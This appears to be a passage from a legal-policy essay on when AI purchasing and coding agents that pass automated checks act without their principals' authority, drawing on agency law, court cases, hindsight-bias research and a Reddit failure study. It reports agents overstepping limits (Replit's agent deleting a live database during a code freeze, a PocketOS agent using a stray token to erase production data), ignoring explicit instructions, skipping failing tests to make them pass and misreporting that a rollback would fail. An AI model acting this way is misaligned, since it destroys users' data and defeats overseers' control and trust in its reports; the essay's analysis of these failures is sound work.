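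Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* keeps fairly close to the human standard. In Kolt's example, a user wants an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months by selling things online, but doesn't say which platform to use, which customers to approach or how to market the products. A human agent would have to interpret these instructions, infer what the principal wanted and sometimes ask. Kolt expects AI agents to go through a similar process, and thinks they will need subtler rules than avoiding illegal conduct. One suggestion is to place their discretion under a duty of loyalty. Another is to train agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, which should make them more willing to seek clarification.

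Human agents must tell the principal about material facts that they know or should know, but Kolt acknowledges that how to establish what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question. Because AI systems can already deceive people and strategically withhold information, Kolt rejects the older view that a program merely follows its programming and so raises no questions about honesty. This seems right, but it leaves a tribunal with a legal duty that depends on a mental state nobody can reliably detect.

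Desai and Riedl try to avoid the problem by treating the law of human agents as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", which engineers can build toward. Reasonable belief then becomes a design requirement, so the software should fill gaps in its instructions as a sensible person would. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to the user and disclosure that an AI agent is acting on someone's behalf. They also suggest that a company might use rigorous tests to show that it had followed good practice, and that a statute could protect companies that did.

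A tribunal could probably judge whether a platform had built and tested its agent properly, since test results are ordinary evidence. But whether the agent had authority to buy the Newark ticket is a separate question. An agent that handles 9,990 out of 10,000 bookings sensibly has still made ten bad ones, and those ten customers will want their money back.

Desai and Riedl suggest using logs and explanations to assess individual purchases. In the courier example, the software could report that it chose the expensive service because the request was urgent and had no price limit. That might help show whether the choice fell within its authority. They caution, however, that a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its action. A model can easily write a plausible justification for a bad purchase. Desai and Riedl also doubt that an explanation should determine liability.

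The most practical course may be to drop the subjective half of the test. Kolt cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that courts can hold AI systems to objective standards even though the systems have no intentions. A tribunal would ask what a reasonable human agent would have believed if given the same request, history and search results. This information is easier to establish for software than for people, because a platform can log exactly what the model received. "Notice" could then mean that a fact was in the model's input. This might be harsh on a platform whose agent received 400 pages of old email and missed one line about a cello, although a human agent with the same file would also be faulted for missing it.

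The tribunal would also have to decide how skilled the imaginary agent is. Under the duty of care, a human agent with special skills must act with the care that fits those skills. If an AI agent can compare every connection through Newark in a second, a tribunal could reasonably expect more from it than from a person checking a timetable and making phone calls.

Dropping the subjective half removes a limit that applies to human agents, who have no authority to do something they know the principal wouldn't want, even if the wording of their instructions allows it. The nearest substitute is what the platform knew, because its employees have actual beliefs and produce documents. Desai and Riedl point out that under OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models, the platform's instructions rank above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. If the platform had instructed its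 agent to favor a particular booking site, the tribunal could consider that instruction without having to decide whether a machine can hold beliefs.

### Courts that looked behind a valid act

Company law offers some precedent for testing an act again after it has met every formal condition. Directors must use their powers for others, and they sometimes follow every rule while defeating its purpose.

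In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), dissident shareholders planned to challenge the company's management at the annual meeting, which the bylaws set for January 11, 1972. In October 1971, the directors amended the bylaws, moved the meeting up to December 8 and put it in Cortland, a small town in upstate New York. This left the dissidents much less time to win over other shareholders. Delaware's statute allowed the change, and management argued that it had complied strictly with the law. The trial court found that management had acted to keep itself in office, but it refused an injunction, partly because the dissidents had been slow to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible", and restored the January date.

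The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Eclairs Group v. JKX Oil & Gas* (2015). British public companies can require people with an interest in their shares to disclose information about it. JKX's articles of association (its constitution) also let the directors suspend a shareholder's voting rights if they reasonably believed the answers were false or materially incorrect. In 2013 the directors feared that two large shareholders, Eclairs and Glengary, were attempting a raid on the company. They asked the shareholders about any agreement between them, decided the answers were inaccurate, and suspended their votes shortly before the annual general meeting. With their votes, the two could have blocked several resolutions.

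The trial judge accepted that the directors had reasonable grounds for doubting the answers, so they had met the condition in the articles. But he found that most of them had acted to ensure the resolutions passed, and he set the suspension aside. The Court of Appeal disagreed by two to one, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored his decision. Lord Sumption explained that the power existed to obtain information, to protect the company from the effects of not having it, and to penalize shareholders who withheld it, not to influence a vote. In his account, the rule applies when someone acts within the scope of a power but for an improper reason, so a court has to examine the directors' actual reasons.

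Section 171 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires directors to follow the company's constitution and to use their powers only for the purposes for which those powers were given. A verifier could check much of a director's compliance with the first requirement, but not with the second.

Both cases help the traveler if the agent chose Newark because the platform earned a commission, but much less if the agent just made a bad choice. The directors in both cases knew what they were doing and wanted the result that the court condemned, whereas an agent that just chooses badly has no improper purpose. The reasonable-belief test can also cover bad choices, since a sincere belief can be unreasonable.

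A third case, *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), from Singapore, had the opposite outcome. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. B2C2's program normally set its prices from the exchange's list of current orders, but its programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for times when the list contained too little data. In April 2017 a mistake in Quoine's systems cut off the data Quoine's program needed to place new orders, and the list emptied. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

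Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The exchange's terms said filled orders were irreversible. Quoine argued, among other things, that the trades were void because the customers had made them by mistake and B2C2 knew it. The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contract claim. No human on either side had thought about these trades when they happened, so the majority asked whether, up to the time of the trades, the programmer had known or should have known that nobody would accept such an offer except by mistake, and had meant to exploit that. It found he hadn't. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of a trade.

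Lord Mance, who had also sat in *Eclairs*, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen a serious error. A tribunal would take a similar approach to the Newark ticket if it imagined a human in the agent's place.

*Quoine* supports the platform less than it first appears to, because B2C2 was trading for itself and owed the customers no loyalty, whereas an agent is supposed to act in its principal's interest. The case is more relevant to a seller that relied on a valid order. The majority's method also depended on the programs being deterministic, meaning that they always produce the same output from the same input and do only what their programmer set them to do. Someone at B2C2 had typed in the fallback price and could explain why, but nobody at the platform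 decided that an hour was enough for customs at Newark, so a tribunal would find no programmer's view to examine.

### How reliable is the tribunal?

The tribunal can consider more evidence than the verifier, but it is slower and more expensive, and it also makes mistakes. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts answer questions about agents' authority slowly and in retrospect, using processes disconnected from the systems that caused the dispute. *Eclairs* took two and a half years and *Quoine* nearly three, although *Schnell* took only about six weeks because a meeting was imminent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which went to a tribunal designed for small claims, the customer consulted the chatbot in November 2022 and won about 812 Canadian dollars in February 2024. Few people would pay a lawyer to argue about an $840 ticket, and a bank employee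 with a queue of disputes won't spend a day reading conversations.

Testimony is also hard to rely on. After missing a flight, almost any traveler will say, and may sincerely believe, that they would never have accepted one hour. The platform has an equally strong interest in describing the choice as reasonable. The Restatement's test makes this less of a problem because it concerns what the traveler conveyed and what the agent could infer from it. Records from before the dispute therefore deserve more weight than anything either side says later, although the platform controls most of them.

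Hindsight bias may be harder to deal with. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes this from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that someone who caused an accident must have been careless. A tribunal that knows the traveler ended up stranded in Newark is prone to both errors.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on judgments of negligence. They assigned 76 Stanford undergraduates to three versions of a story about a drawbridge in Duluth. Each version was an audio recording of about half an hour with slides, and the same actors played the corresponding roles in all three.

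In the foresight version, a city committee was deciding whether to pay for a bridge operator during the winter, when the river was normally frozen and no boats used it. An operator could raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. In the hindsight version, the city had decided against hiring one, a flood had followed, and the owner of a damaged bakery was suing. Participants had to decide whether a flood had been likely enough that the city should have hired an operator. The third version was the same trial, but the judge also warned participants about hindsight and told them to consider other ways events could have turned out.

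All three groups worked from a formula by the American judge Learned Hand. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of the foresight group thought the city should hire an operator, while 56.9% of the two hindsight groups combined thought it should have done so. With 76 participants, that corresponds to 6 out of 25 and 29 out of 51. The hindsight groups also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood. The judge's warning made no significant difference.

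This was a small experiment with students who decided alone and had no real money at stake. Choosing a precaution also differs from judging a lawsuit, and some participants may have felt sorry for the baker. Still, the gap is large, and Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies that found the bias in surgeons, physicians and nurses. They also cite studies in which warning people, urging them to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers did little to reduce the bias.

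Hand's formula shows when hindsight bias would matter for a flight. Suppose a missed connection costs the traveler $400 for a hotel and a new ticket. Paying $30 more for the three-hour connection is worthwhile if the chance of missing the shorter one exceeds 30/400, or 7.5%. With one hour for customs and a bag to recheck, most people would put the chance well above that before the trip, so hindsight wouldn't change the answer. Suppose instead that the shorter connection is 90 minutes and the safer ticket costs $60 more, the most the $900 limit allows. The threshold rises to 15%. A careful person might have estimated 10% beforehand, which would justify the cheaper ticket, but a tribunal that knows the traveler missed the flight might estimate 25% and decide against the platform because of the bias alone.

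Knowing the outcome can sometimes be informative. Someone who doesn't know how long customs takes at Newark can learn a little from one passenger's failure to get through in an hour. But passengers who do get through in time rarely complain, so a tribunal sees a very unrepresentative sample of one-hour connections.

The legal safeguard is to judge the agent by what it knew or should have known when it acted. Section 2.01 already requires this, and jurors in negligence cases receive similar instructions. Kamin and Rachlinski's third group shows that an instruction alone may achieve little. As a stronger measure, they discuss splitting a trial so that the people judging the conduct don't know the outcome. They expect this to be very difficult, since jurors can usually guess from the lawsuit that an accident happened.

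Keeping hindsight out should be easier in a dispute over a ticket, which a bank or an arbitrator can often decide on paper. A clerk could remove everything dated after the purchase and pass on the request, the AI agent's search results and the itinerary. The reviewer would then have much the same information the AI agent had, and could ask an experienced travel agent which ticket they would have booked. Some travelers also complain as soon as they read the confirmation, before anyone knows whether they would have made the connection.

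## How an act passes the check and is later held unauthorized

A verifier permits or refuses an act, and a tribunal with the whole record finds that the principal did or did not authorize it. The table shows the four possible combinations for 10,000 acts by AI agents, with invented counts. A refused act counts as "authorized" if the principal's instructions, read for their purpose, would have covered it.

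| Invented counts | Authorized on a purposive reading | Not authorized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passed | 9,603 | 97 | 9,700 |
| Check refused | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 9,783 | 217 | 10,000 |

The Newark ticket is probably one of the 97 unauthorized acts that passed the check. Those 97 are about 1% of the acts that passed, as a platform would point out, but 45% of the 217 unauthorized acts, as a customer's lawyer would. The check also stopped 180 acts that the principals wanted, which is 60% of its refusals but under 2% of all wanted acts.

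A real tribunal sees only disputed acts. Suppose 30 of the 97 principals complain, along with 60 others whose agents acted as authorized. Only a third of the complaints are then justified, though the check performed as before.

### Complaints that look similar

Some of those 60 people may regret a purchase that they wanted when the agent made it. American card rules let consumers dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin notes that this gives a customer who dislikes the agent's choice an incentive to describe the problem in those terms. Records from before the purchase are the best way to tell regret from a real lack of authority.

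Fraud and stolen credentials are different because the person behind the payment never had any authority. The law firm FBT Gibbons notes that fraud models detect signs such as stolen credentials, account takeovers and mismatched devices. In the disputes discussed here, the agent, the account and the card are all genuine, so a merchant can't answer the complaint with the usual defense of a genuine session, a confirmed payment and a delivered product. Prompt injection is a borderline case because the agent is genuine but an outsider has redirected it. It seems better to treat it as fraud.

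Software faults are easier to distinguish. If the verifier passed a $950 ticket against a $900 limit, correct code will refuse that ticket when someone repeats the check, but it will still pass the Newark ticket.

*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on digital identity, sorts failures of delegated authority into five categories. In the first four, authority may lack proper limits, leave no adequate record, go unenforced at the moment of action, or rest on identity checks that don't establish continuing authority. In the fifth, the system misinterprets authority that is otherwise in order: "The policy check passes. The subject's intent is violated." The draft compares this to a person who goes out for milk and returns with the wrong kind. AI agents act faster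 and at a larger scale, without the pause in which a human helper might have asked for clarification.

The draft lists possible failures but gives no counts. Its fifth category is also narrower than the group of 97, because the draft places some failures from outdated permissions under enforcement and those from combined permissions under limits. An act can pass the check and later be held unauthorized in at least five ways.

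### The mandate is silent

The one-hour connection is the simplest case. The traveler would probably win against the platform unless every other ticket under $900 arrived too late.

A user's silence about a condition does little by itself to determine whether a purchase was authorized. Goodwin asks whether a platform may treat a purchase as authorized once it meets the most important conditions, given that every merchant has its own return policy. Suppose the agent had bought the three-hour connection on a nonrefundable fare, and the traveler had said nothing about refunds. A tribunal would very likely find for the platform, because people who ask for an economy ticket under a price limit often accept such fares. The answer would change if the traveler had told the agent that the trip depended on a pending visa.

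If a user's instructions for booking a flight mention neither connection time nor refunds, the verifier cannot distinguish between the two omissions. But nearly everyone wants enough time to catch the second flight, while many people would give up the right to a refund to save $100.

### The instruction never reached the verifier

Sometimes the principal stated the condition, but the software that controlled the act never received it. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway.

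Luitel explains how the order could go through. Many websites use OAuth, a protocol that lets an application use an access token instead of the user's password. The user may have approved that access weeks earlier, and the token still permits checkout. The retailer sees a valid token and fills the order, but only the platform has the instruction not to buy. Afterward the retailer can show the order, the platform the instruction, and the payment service the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

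Between the user and the platform, it is about as certain as such cases get that the purchase was unauthorized. The user forbade it, so no reasonable agent could have believed the user wanted it. A later message saying "fine, get the blue one" would reverse that conclusion. Keeping the shirt and wearing it for a month would probably reverse it too, by ratifying the order.

The retailer's position is better. By giving the application standing access to the account, the user arguably led the retailer to believe that the application's orders were authorized. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. Under that law, software can probably bind its user to a purchase, but an individual may be able to cancel if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. If the user had clicked through a confirmation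 screen, the retailer would have a much stronger claim to the $30.

A similar incident with more at stake occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit (Fortune, 2025). According to Lemkin's posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while a "code and action freeze" was in force. "The freeze was words; the credentials were real," according to *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. The freeze was text that the model could ignore, and one credential worked for both the development database and the live one.

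The only check here was the database's test of the credential, which is much cruder than anything in AP2, and the credential passed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and a tribunal would almost certainly find it unauthorized. To avoid that finding, Replit would have to show that Lemkin had lifted the freeze or ordered this particular change.

The agent also wrote a confession that described panicking and violating instructions. A tribunal shouldn't put much weight on it, because the agent had also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He then recovered the data himself, which would also reduce any damages.

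*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another deletion, from April 2026. A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to erase the volume that held the live database. Even if nobody had forbidden this, a tribunal would very likely find that work on the test system didn't include destroying the live one.

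### The act satisfies only the letter of a constraint

In FBT Gibbons's main example, a user asks an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent buys a substitute from a new vendor and pays extra for overnight delivery so the office won't run out. The charge goes on a corporate card, and the office manager or the accounts department flags it as unauthorized. The platform can show that the order was within its substitution rule and below the spending cap.

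An agent asked to buy the "usual" toner has to decide what "usual" means. As FBT Gibbons observes, it might mean the toner the user bought last, the one they buy most often, a preferred brand or one from the employer's approved vendor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives a similar request, for a regular grocery order every Sunday, as an example of implied authority that leaves the agent some discretion. So the user can't object merely because the agent exercised judgment.

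A tribunal would probably consider the substitute, the vendor and the delivery charge separately. If the company switched on the substitution rule, it accepted that the agent might buy a different toner. The new vendor matters more if the company keeps a list of approved vendors and the agent had access to it. The extra charge for overnight delivery is the hardest to defend, because a request for the usual toner suggests the usual delivery too.

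The toner would most likely be held authorized and the premium for overnight delivery unauthorized, but this is much less predictable than the shirt case. The stock level could change the second finding. If the agent could see that the last cartridge was nearly empty and the office had invoices to print in the morning, a sensible assistant might well have paid the premium, though hardly anyone would have with three cartridges in the cupboard.

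### Circumstances changed after signing

Suppose a company signs a mandate on Monday for an agent to book 40 hotel rooms in Denver, where it plans to hold a sales meeting. The mandate runs until Friday. On Wednesday the company cancels the meeting, but nobody revokes the mandate, and on Thursday the agent finds suitable rooms and books them. The booking satisfies every constraint in the mandate, because none of them mentions the meeting.

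Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution", meaning that a credential continues to authorize acts after its purpose has ended. As with the customs strike at Newark, the legal answer depends almost entirely on whether the agent had notice of the change. If the cancellation was in a mailbox the agent was reading, the company would almost certainly win. If the sales director only told a few colleagues in the corridor, the booking was probably authorized and the company would have to pay for the rooms. Logs of what the agent received should usually settle whether it had notice.

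Engineers may want a stricter rule than this. In the University of Texas at Austin slides, an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, and lapses if the reviewed content or conditions change before execution. That makes sense for a program that publishes grades. A tribunal would overlook many such changes, because it would ask whether a sensible principal would have cared about them.

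The principal's condition may also change. Bucci and colleagues propose that software track whether the person behind a mandate can still direct or revoke it, using five states ranging from normal to permanently incapacitated. If the Lisbon traveler were unconscious in a hospital when the agent bought the ticket, the purchase would still pass every present-day check. A tribunal would probably find the ticket authorized if the agent had no sign of the illness, but this is uncertain, and a message from the hospital in the traveler's inbox could reverse that finding. Bucci and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to decide that a principal is incapacitated.

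### Each step is allowed, but not the combination

An agent can combine several permissions to do something that none of the people who granted them intended. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent place orders of up to $500 without a manager's approval. A team asks for a $1,400 workstation, and the agent buys the parts in three orders of $490, $470 and $440, each of which passes the check.

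A tribunal would very probably treat the three orders as one $1,400 purchase, since the limit was meant to let a manager see anything larger than $500. It would reach the opposite conclusion if the orders came from different people who each needed something, or if managers had known about split orders for years and accepted them. A constraint on total spending, if somebody had set one, would have stopped the third order.

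A spending cap would not prevent purchases that make no sense together. Suppose the Lisbon traveler signs one mandate for the flight and another for a hotel. The hotel booking is nonrefundable and for Thursday night, but the flight arrives on Friday evening. Each purchase complies with its own mandate. If one agent made both bookings, the traveler has an excellent case against the platform. If two agents from different platforms made them, and neither could see the other's booking, each booking was probably authorized and the traveler bears the cost of the unused room.

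### When the check blocks what the principal wanted

The 180 wrongly refused acts rarely become disputes, because no charge appears on a card statement. Suppose the traveler said "about $900" but the mandate was written with a maximum of $900. The only flight that arrives in time costs $903. The site refuses the order, and by the next morning the fare is $1,150.

On a purposive reading, "about $900" almost certainly covers $903, unless the traveler had said there was only $900 in the account. Unlike in the other cases, the traveler has no payment to reverse. The complaint would be that the platform translated the request badly, and the loss would be the $247 difference in fare. Many travelers would never find out, since they would see only a message that the agent couldn't find a suitable flight.

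Complaints are therefore a poor guide to the balance between the two errors. A platform that counts only disputes will think its constraints are too loose, and may keep tightening them long past the point its customers would prefer.

### How often agents depart from what users wanted

The most detailed evidence on such failures comes from reports on Reddit. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight communities that discuss AI agents, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They drew up a first list of failure types from 120 posts, used a language model to look for types they had missed, and ended with 23 categories. They counted only failures in how an agent carried out a delegated task, so they excluded coding problems that were too hard for the agent.

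A language model then sorted all the posts and found 6,623 instances of failure described in 4,367 of them. On 95 posts that two of the researchers also labeled, the model's labels were right about 95% of the time, but it missed roughly a third of the failures the researchers found. The table gives the categories closest to the disputes discussed here.

| Category | What the agent did | Instances | Share of reported failures |
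|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Deceptive optimization | Passed a test but missed its point | 127 | 1.9% |
| Over-escalation | Asked for approval it didn't need | 81 | 1.2% |
| Environment adaptation failure | Kept to a plan that events had overtaken | 35 | 0.5% |

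Deceptive optimization is the closest match to satisfying only the letter of a constraint. In one paraphrased post, a user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. A tribunal would readily hold that act unauthorized, unless the user had said that the only aim was to release the program that night.

The percentages are shares of reported failures. They don't measure how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks the posters had delegated without trouble. Most of the posts also omit whether software had checked the act first, so the study doesn't provide real counts to replace the invented ones. Programmers wrote many of the posts, so the failures they reported may differ from those that occur with purchases.

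Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether they had experienced those kinds of failure. The ranking of categories by experience had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement), which is another reason for caution. The survey figures are rough too, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Four of the 17 who rated deceptive optimization said they had experienced it.

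The participants thought that more serious failures were generally harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the categories. If they are right, many principals never discover the acts they had the best grounds to dispute. The participants rated over-escalation as one of the least serious failures, so users may seldom post about it, and the 81 reports probably understate how common it is.

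An unauthorized act can also turn out well. Mittal and colleagues cite a finding by Pochampally, An and Chen that users often felt regret when an agent exceeded what they had meant to authorize, even if they rated the result a success.

### Rulings, complaints and hypotheticals

No court or tribunal appears to have decided yet whether an AI agent that passed a check exceeded its user's mandate. The connecting flight, the shirt and the toner are hypotheticals by people who expect such disputes. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS happened, but the accounts of them mention no ruling. In June, Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who answers to harmed consumers "wide open".

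The nearest appellate decision is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, from August 2026. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and a district court temporarily barred the assistant from the site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the federal appeals court lifted that order because the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court reached this view partly because Perplexity's instructions passed through the user's own machine. It called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026).

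Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best product or price for a user. This resembles the toner dispute, but Amazon made the argument to show harm to itself, and the court found the evidence weak and abstract. No user was complaining about a purchase. The decision was also preliminary and left contract and tort claims open.

*OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in November on California's suit against OpenAI, which is still only a complaint. The state alleges that 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the dispute is about harm to an outsider. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a ruling, but it concerned wrong information that the airline's own chatbot gave to a customer.

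Courts might not apply agency law when a suitable case arises. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article in which DeMott calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and the legal agent of neither. DeMott warns that borrowing selectively from agency law could separate its terms from the rules that give them meaning. Mik goes further and doubts that customers always see a company and its software as separate parties, as apparent authority requires. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

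Every prediction based on the reasonable-belief test is therefore less certain, because the test would apply only by analogy. The shirt and code freeze cases would probably be decided the same way under an ordinary contract, because few tribunals would excuse a service that did what its customer had expressly forbidden. The toner and one-hour connection cases would depend much more on what the platform had promised in its terms.

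## Whether the gap can be closed before the act

A minimum connection time would have stopped the Newark ticket, and somebody could have written that rule in a few minutes. A platform could add it now and add another rule after each bad booking, but there is an old argument that the rules would never cover everything its customers want.

Nobody can foresee every circumstance that would change what a principal wants. Writing conditions down takes effort, so people also leave out foreseeable ones that seem unlikely to matter. And a verifier can check a written condition only if it can observe the facts the condition depends on. Any mandate will therefore lack some conditions the principal wants, and sooner or later an act will meet every written condition and break an unwritten one.

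Economists and legal scholars developed this argument for contracts between people, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) extended it to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function, the formula whose value it learns to maximize, to a contract that doesn't specify the right behavior in every situation. Human contracts, they write, are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", but people manage because laws and shared norms outside the contracts fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could draw on these laws and norms as people do.

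Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, call a contract obligationally complete if it assigns some obligation in every circumstance, and informationally incomplete if it lumps together circumstances that call for different obligations. An AP2 mandate is both. Because anything it doesn't mention is permitted, it determines whether each order is allowed, but it treats the one-hour connection the same as the three-hour one.

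### Narrower mandates

The premise about foresight looks strong. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a trip can combine in more than a million ways, and although most combinations make no difference, nobody could check them all to find the ones that do. The best reply is that a principal needs less foresight if the agent has less to decide. If the traveler had named the exact flights, they would probably have noticed the one-hour connection while choosing them.

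There is some evidence that naming the exact target in a request helps keep agents within their authorization. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, on 128 maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. When requests named the exact target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed touching anything they shouldn't, and Qwen Code did so in 3% of requests. The rates rose to 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex when requests described the targets only by a range of ticket numbers, without even the word "my" to suggest whose they were.

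A narrow mandate leaves the principal doing much of the agent's work. A traveler who has already compared flights needs an agent only to fill in the payment form. Narrow mandates make more sense for repeat purchases, where an office can give the part number of its usual toner. Even with a narrow mandate, the customs strike can come after the traveler has picked the flight, and a seller can attach an arbitration clause to the exact books Paul ordered.

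### Drafting costs and default terms

The premise about cost comes from a larger debate about when to decide what a legal requirement means. "Leave two hours between flights" is a rule because its content is settled before anyone acts, while "Leave enough time between flights" is a standard, which somebody has to give content later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, for the person deciding what to do and for the adjudicator afterward. When people can work out what a rule requires at little cost, they are also more likely to follow it. An AP2 verifier is an extreme case, because it can apply a rule at almost no cost but can't apply a standard at all.

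Scott and Triantis made a similar point about contracts. Parties can spend money at the front end, on drafting, or at the back end, on litigation. Commercial contracts are full of vague terms such as "best efforts", although some theorists had predicted that parties would avoid them because courts can't easily verify them. Scott and Triantis explained that vague terms save drafting costs, and that the parties pay for litigation only over the contingency that happens, and may avoid even that by settling.

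Suppose a constraint on connection times costs $40 to write. Without it, one booking in 1,000 leads to a dispute that costs $500, which averages out at $0.50 a booking. If the constraint prevents all those disputes, it pays for itself after 80 bookings:

$40 ÷ ($500 × 1/1,000) = 80.

A traveler who books four trips a year would need 20 years to recover the cost of drafting the constraint, so it is sensible to leave it out. A platform that handles a million bookings a year would save $500,000 in the first year, and preventing a single dispute would recover the drafting cost twelve times over. Such a platform therefore has reason to write standard default terms once and include them in every mandate unless the customer removes them.

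Platforms may not need many default terms, either. Yang and colleagues wrote eight general statements of scope for their maintenance tasks, such as permission to delete only files in a given environment that belong to a given user and project. Combined with the users' requests, these gave the right answer for all 389 pairs of request and target that came up. But Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the benchmark's answer key, and no platform has such a key for its customers.

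A bigger problem with defaults is that they also stop purchases people want. Some customers would take a 90-minute connection to save money. Suppose each wrongly refused booking costs the customer $10, in time or a higher fare. If the two-hour rule wrongly refuses one booking in 200, the average cost is $0.05 a booking, and the rule pays for itself after 89 bookings instead of 80. If it wrongly refuses one in 20, the cost is $0.50 a booking, which cancels out the entire benefit, and the platform shouldn't adopt the rule however many bookings it handles. Customers could switch the rule off, but each of them would have to notice it and think about it, which is the effort the default was supposed to save. Defaults also won't cover unusual needs, such as those of a customer with a cello.

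A more recent economic model makes the premise about cost look even stronger. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a model by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry in which even tiny drafting costs make an incomplete contract the best choice, however much money is at stake. Suppose a contract recognizes ten grades of performance. Adding an eleventh raises the number of pairs to tell apart from 45 to 55 but improves decisions only in a narrow band of cases. Litigation costs don't have this effect in the model, because the parties pay to verify only what actually happened.

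I would apply this to mandates cautiously.

A mandate is mostly a list of separate conditions, so adding a ban on airport changes doesn't require redrafting the price limit. The model fits trade-offs better, such as how much extra the traveler would pay for each additional half hour at Newark.

### Constraints drafted by a model

Rinehart points out that language models could make drafting almost free and write clauses for edge cases no human would think to include. For example, a model trained on thousands of accounts of missed connections is unlikely to omit customs. This is the most serious objection so far, because it counts against both the premise about foresight and the premise about cost.

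*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which several agents pass work to one another, includes a design of this kind. A separate model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes exactly one rule for each tool. The rule sets the tool's permitted scope and specifies whether the request itself is sufficient authorization, the user must approve first, or the tool is off limits. The system denies a call outside the scope and asks for confirmation if the scope is uncertain.

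The drafting model can't miss a tool, but it can still make a rule too broad, because it sees only the request and the tool list. If the traveler never mentioned the cello, the model has no basis for writing a constraint about it. The model could also read the traveler's email and past bookings, but that would expose the drafting step to text that an attacker may have planted there.

Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, simulated what happens when instructions to an AI system leave out information. A client tells a wealth manager what they need, and the manager passes instructions to an AI system that picks a portfolio and a level of service. The simulation covered eight decisions based on four invented mandates. When the instructions omitted money the client would soon owe, two of the choices left the client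 without enough cash available, even though the software had correctly optimized for what it received. Kurz and colleagues warn that such systems may fill gaps with learned defaults or unsupported assumptions without anyone noticing.

When a model drafts the constraints, the user's work also shifts from writing to reading. Under AP2 the traveler has to approve the constraints, and reading 200 of them at five seconds each would take nearly 17 minutes for one flight. Most people would approve them without reading them all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists as unsettled how to describe a task's scope precisely enough for machines while keeping it comprehensible to users.

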